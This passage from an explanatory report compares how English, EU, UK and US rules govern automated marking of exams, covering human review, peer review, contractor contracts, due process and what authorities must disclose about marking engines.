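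The adjudicator has dealt with a similar complaint, from an MBA student who believed AI had written the feedback on a dissertation. The university denied it, and the adjudicator thought it reasonable to trust the marker's account over the result of an AI detection tool. Dickinson suggests this defence would be harder if AI were an official part of the marking. A university could rely on an academic who checks the AI's marks, but reviewers who see a machine's mark tend to stay close to it, and a proper check would remove most of the saving.

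This is a commentator's argument, not a ruling. It is persuasive if the academic only glanced at the work, but much less so if they marked it before seeing the AI's suggestion.

Marks in England's school exams have a comparable protection, since reviewers may change a mark only if it contains a marking error. That rule is based on the assumption that a trained examiner made a reasonable judgement. If England ever allowed engines to mark alone, Ofqual would have to decide whether reviewers should defer to an engine's mark in the same way.

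### Who governs state tests in the United States

The Every Student Succeeds Act, the main federal law on schools, requires states to test reading and mathematics every year in grades 3 to 8 and once in high school. The tests must be valid, reliable and consistent with recognised professional standards, but the Act does not specify who or what should mark them.

The best-known professional standards are the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* (2014), from three American research and psychology associations. When an algorithm marks complex answers, they call for a record of the reasons and evidence for using it, and a description of the answers at each score level. They also call for organisations to monitor the quality of marking and correct systematic errors. The standards are not laws, but the Act gives them some legal force by requiring tests to be consistent with them.

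The US Department of Education enforces the Act through peer review. Outside experts read a state's documentary evidence about its tests, including how it marks them, usually after the state has introduced a test or changed it substantially. They do not re-mark essays, so a state could pass the review and the following spring have a fault like the one in Massachusetts.

Much of the detailed control over marking comes from contracts between states and testing companies. These can specify how many answers people mark, how closely the engine's marks must match theirs, and what the company pays if something goes wrong. After computer problems disrupted the 2016 tests in Texas, the state imposed penalties worth about $20.7 million on ETS, its contractor at the time. Such contracts make the company answerable to the state but usually give students no claim of their own.

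States can add protections by law, as Texas did when it required human re-marking just below the boundaries between performance levels. Students may also be able to rely on the constitutional right to due process, meaning fair treatment by the state. In 2017 a federal judge in Houston allowed teachers to pursue a due process claim against their school district, which had rated them with a company's secret algorithm and given them no way to check their scores. The case concerned jobs and was settled, but a student denied a diploma because of an unexplained mark could make a similar argument.

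### What authorities have to publish

The rules differ as much on disclosure as on human involvement.

| Rules | Could an engine alone decide the unsampled mark? | What the authority must disclose |
|---|---|---|
| Ofqual's conditions | No | No specific duty to publish an engine's accuracy, since none may mark alone |
| EU AI Act, from December 2027 | Yes, if people oversee the system effectively | An entry in a public register; notice to candidates that AI is in use; an explanation of some decisions on request |
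| EU data protection law | Only by law, contract or explicit consent, with safeguards | To the candidate: that the decision is automated, and meaningful information about how it works |
| UK data protection law | Usually, with safeguards | To the candidate: information about the decision |
| US federal law | Yes | To the public: evidence of the test's technical quality |

European law concentrates on what the individual can find out. In 2025 the Court of Justice ruled in another credit-scoring case that a person must get an intelligible explanation of how the system used their data, and that a complicated formula is not enough. A candidate could therefore expect to learn what influenced the mark, which is difficult to explain if the engine is a neural network. UK data protection law gives exam candidates fewer rights of access and does not entitle them to a copy of their own answers, although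 exam boards have separate arrangements for returning GCSE and A level scripts.

US federal law does little for a student who wants an explanation, but it helps researchers more because it requires states to publish evidence of their tests' technical quality, including online. The law does not specify which figures states must publish. Rhode Island's 2025 technical report, for instance, does not say how often the engine and people agreed during live essay marking.

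None of these rules expressly requires an authority to estimate how many unchecked answers have the wrong mark. Outsiders can make a rough estimate for Texas only because the state chose to publish separate results for its random and low-confidence samples.
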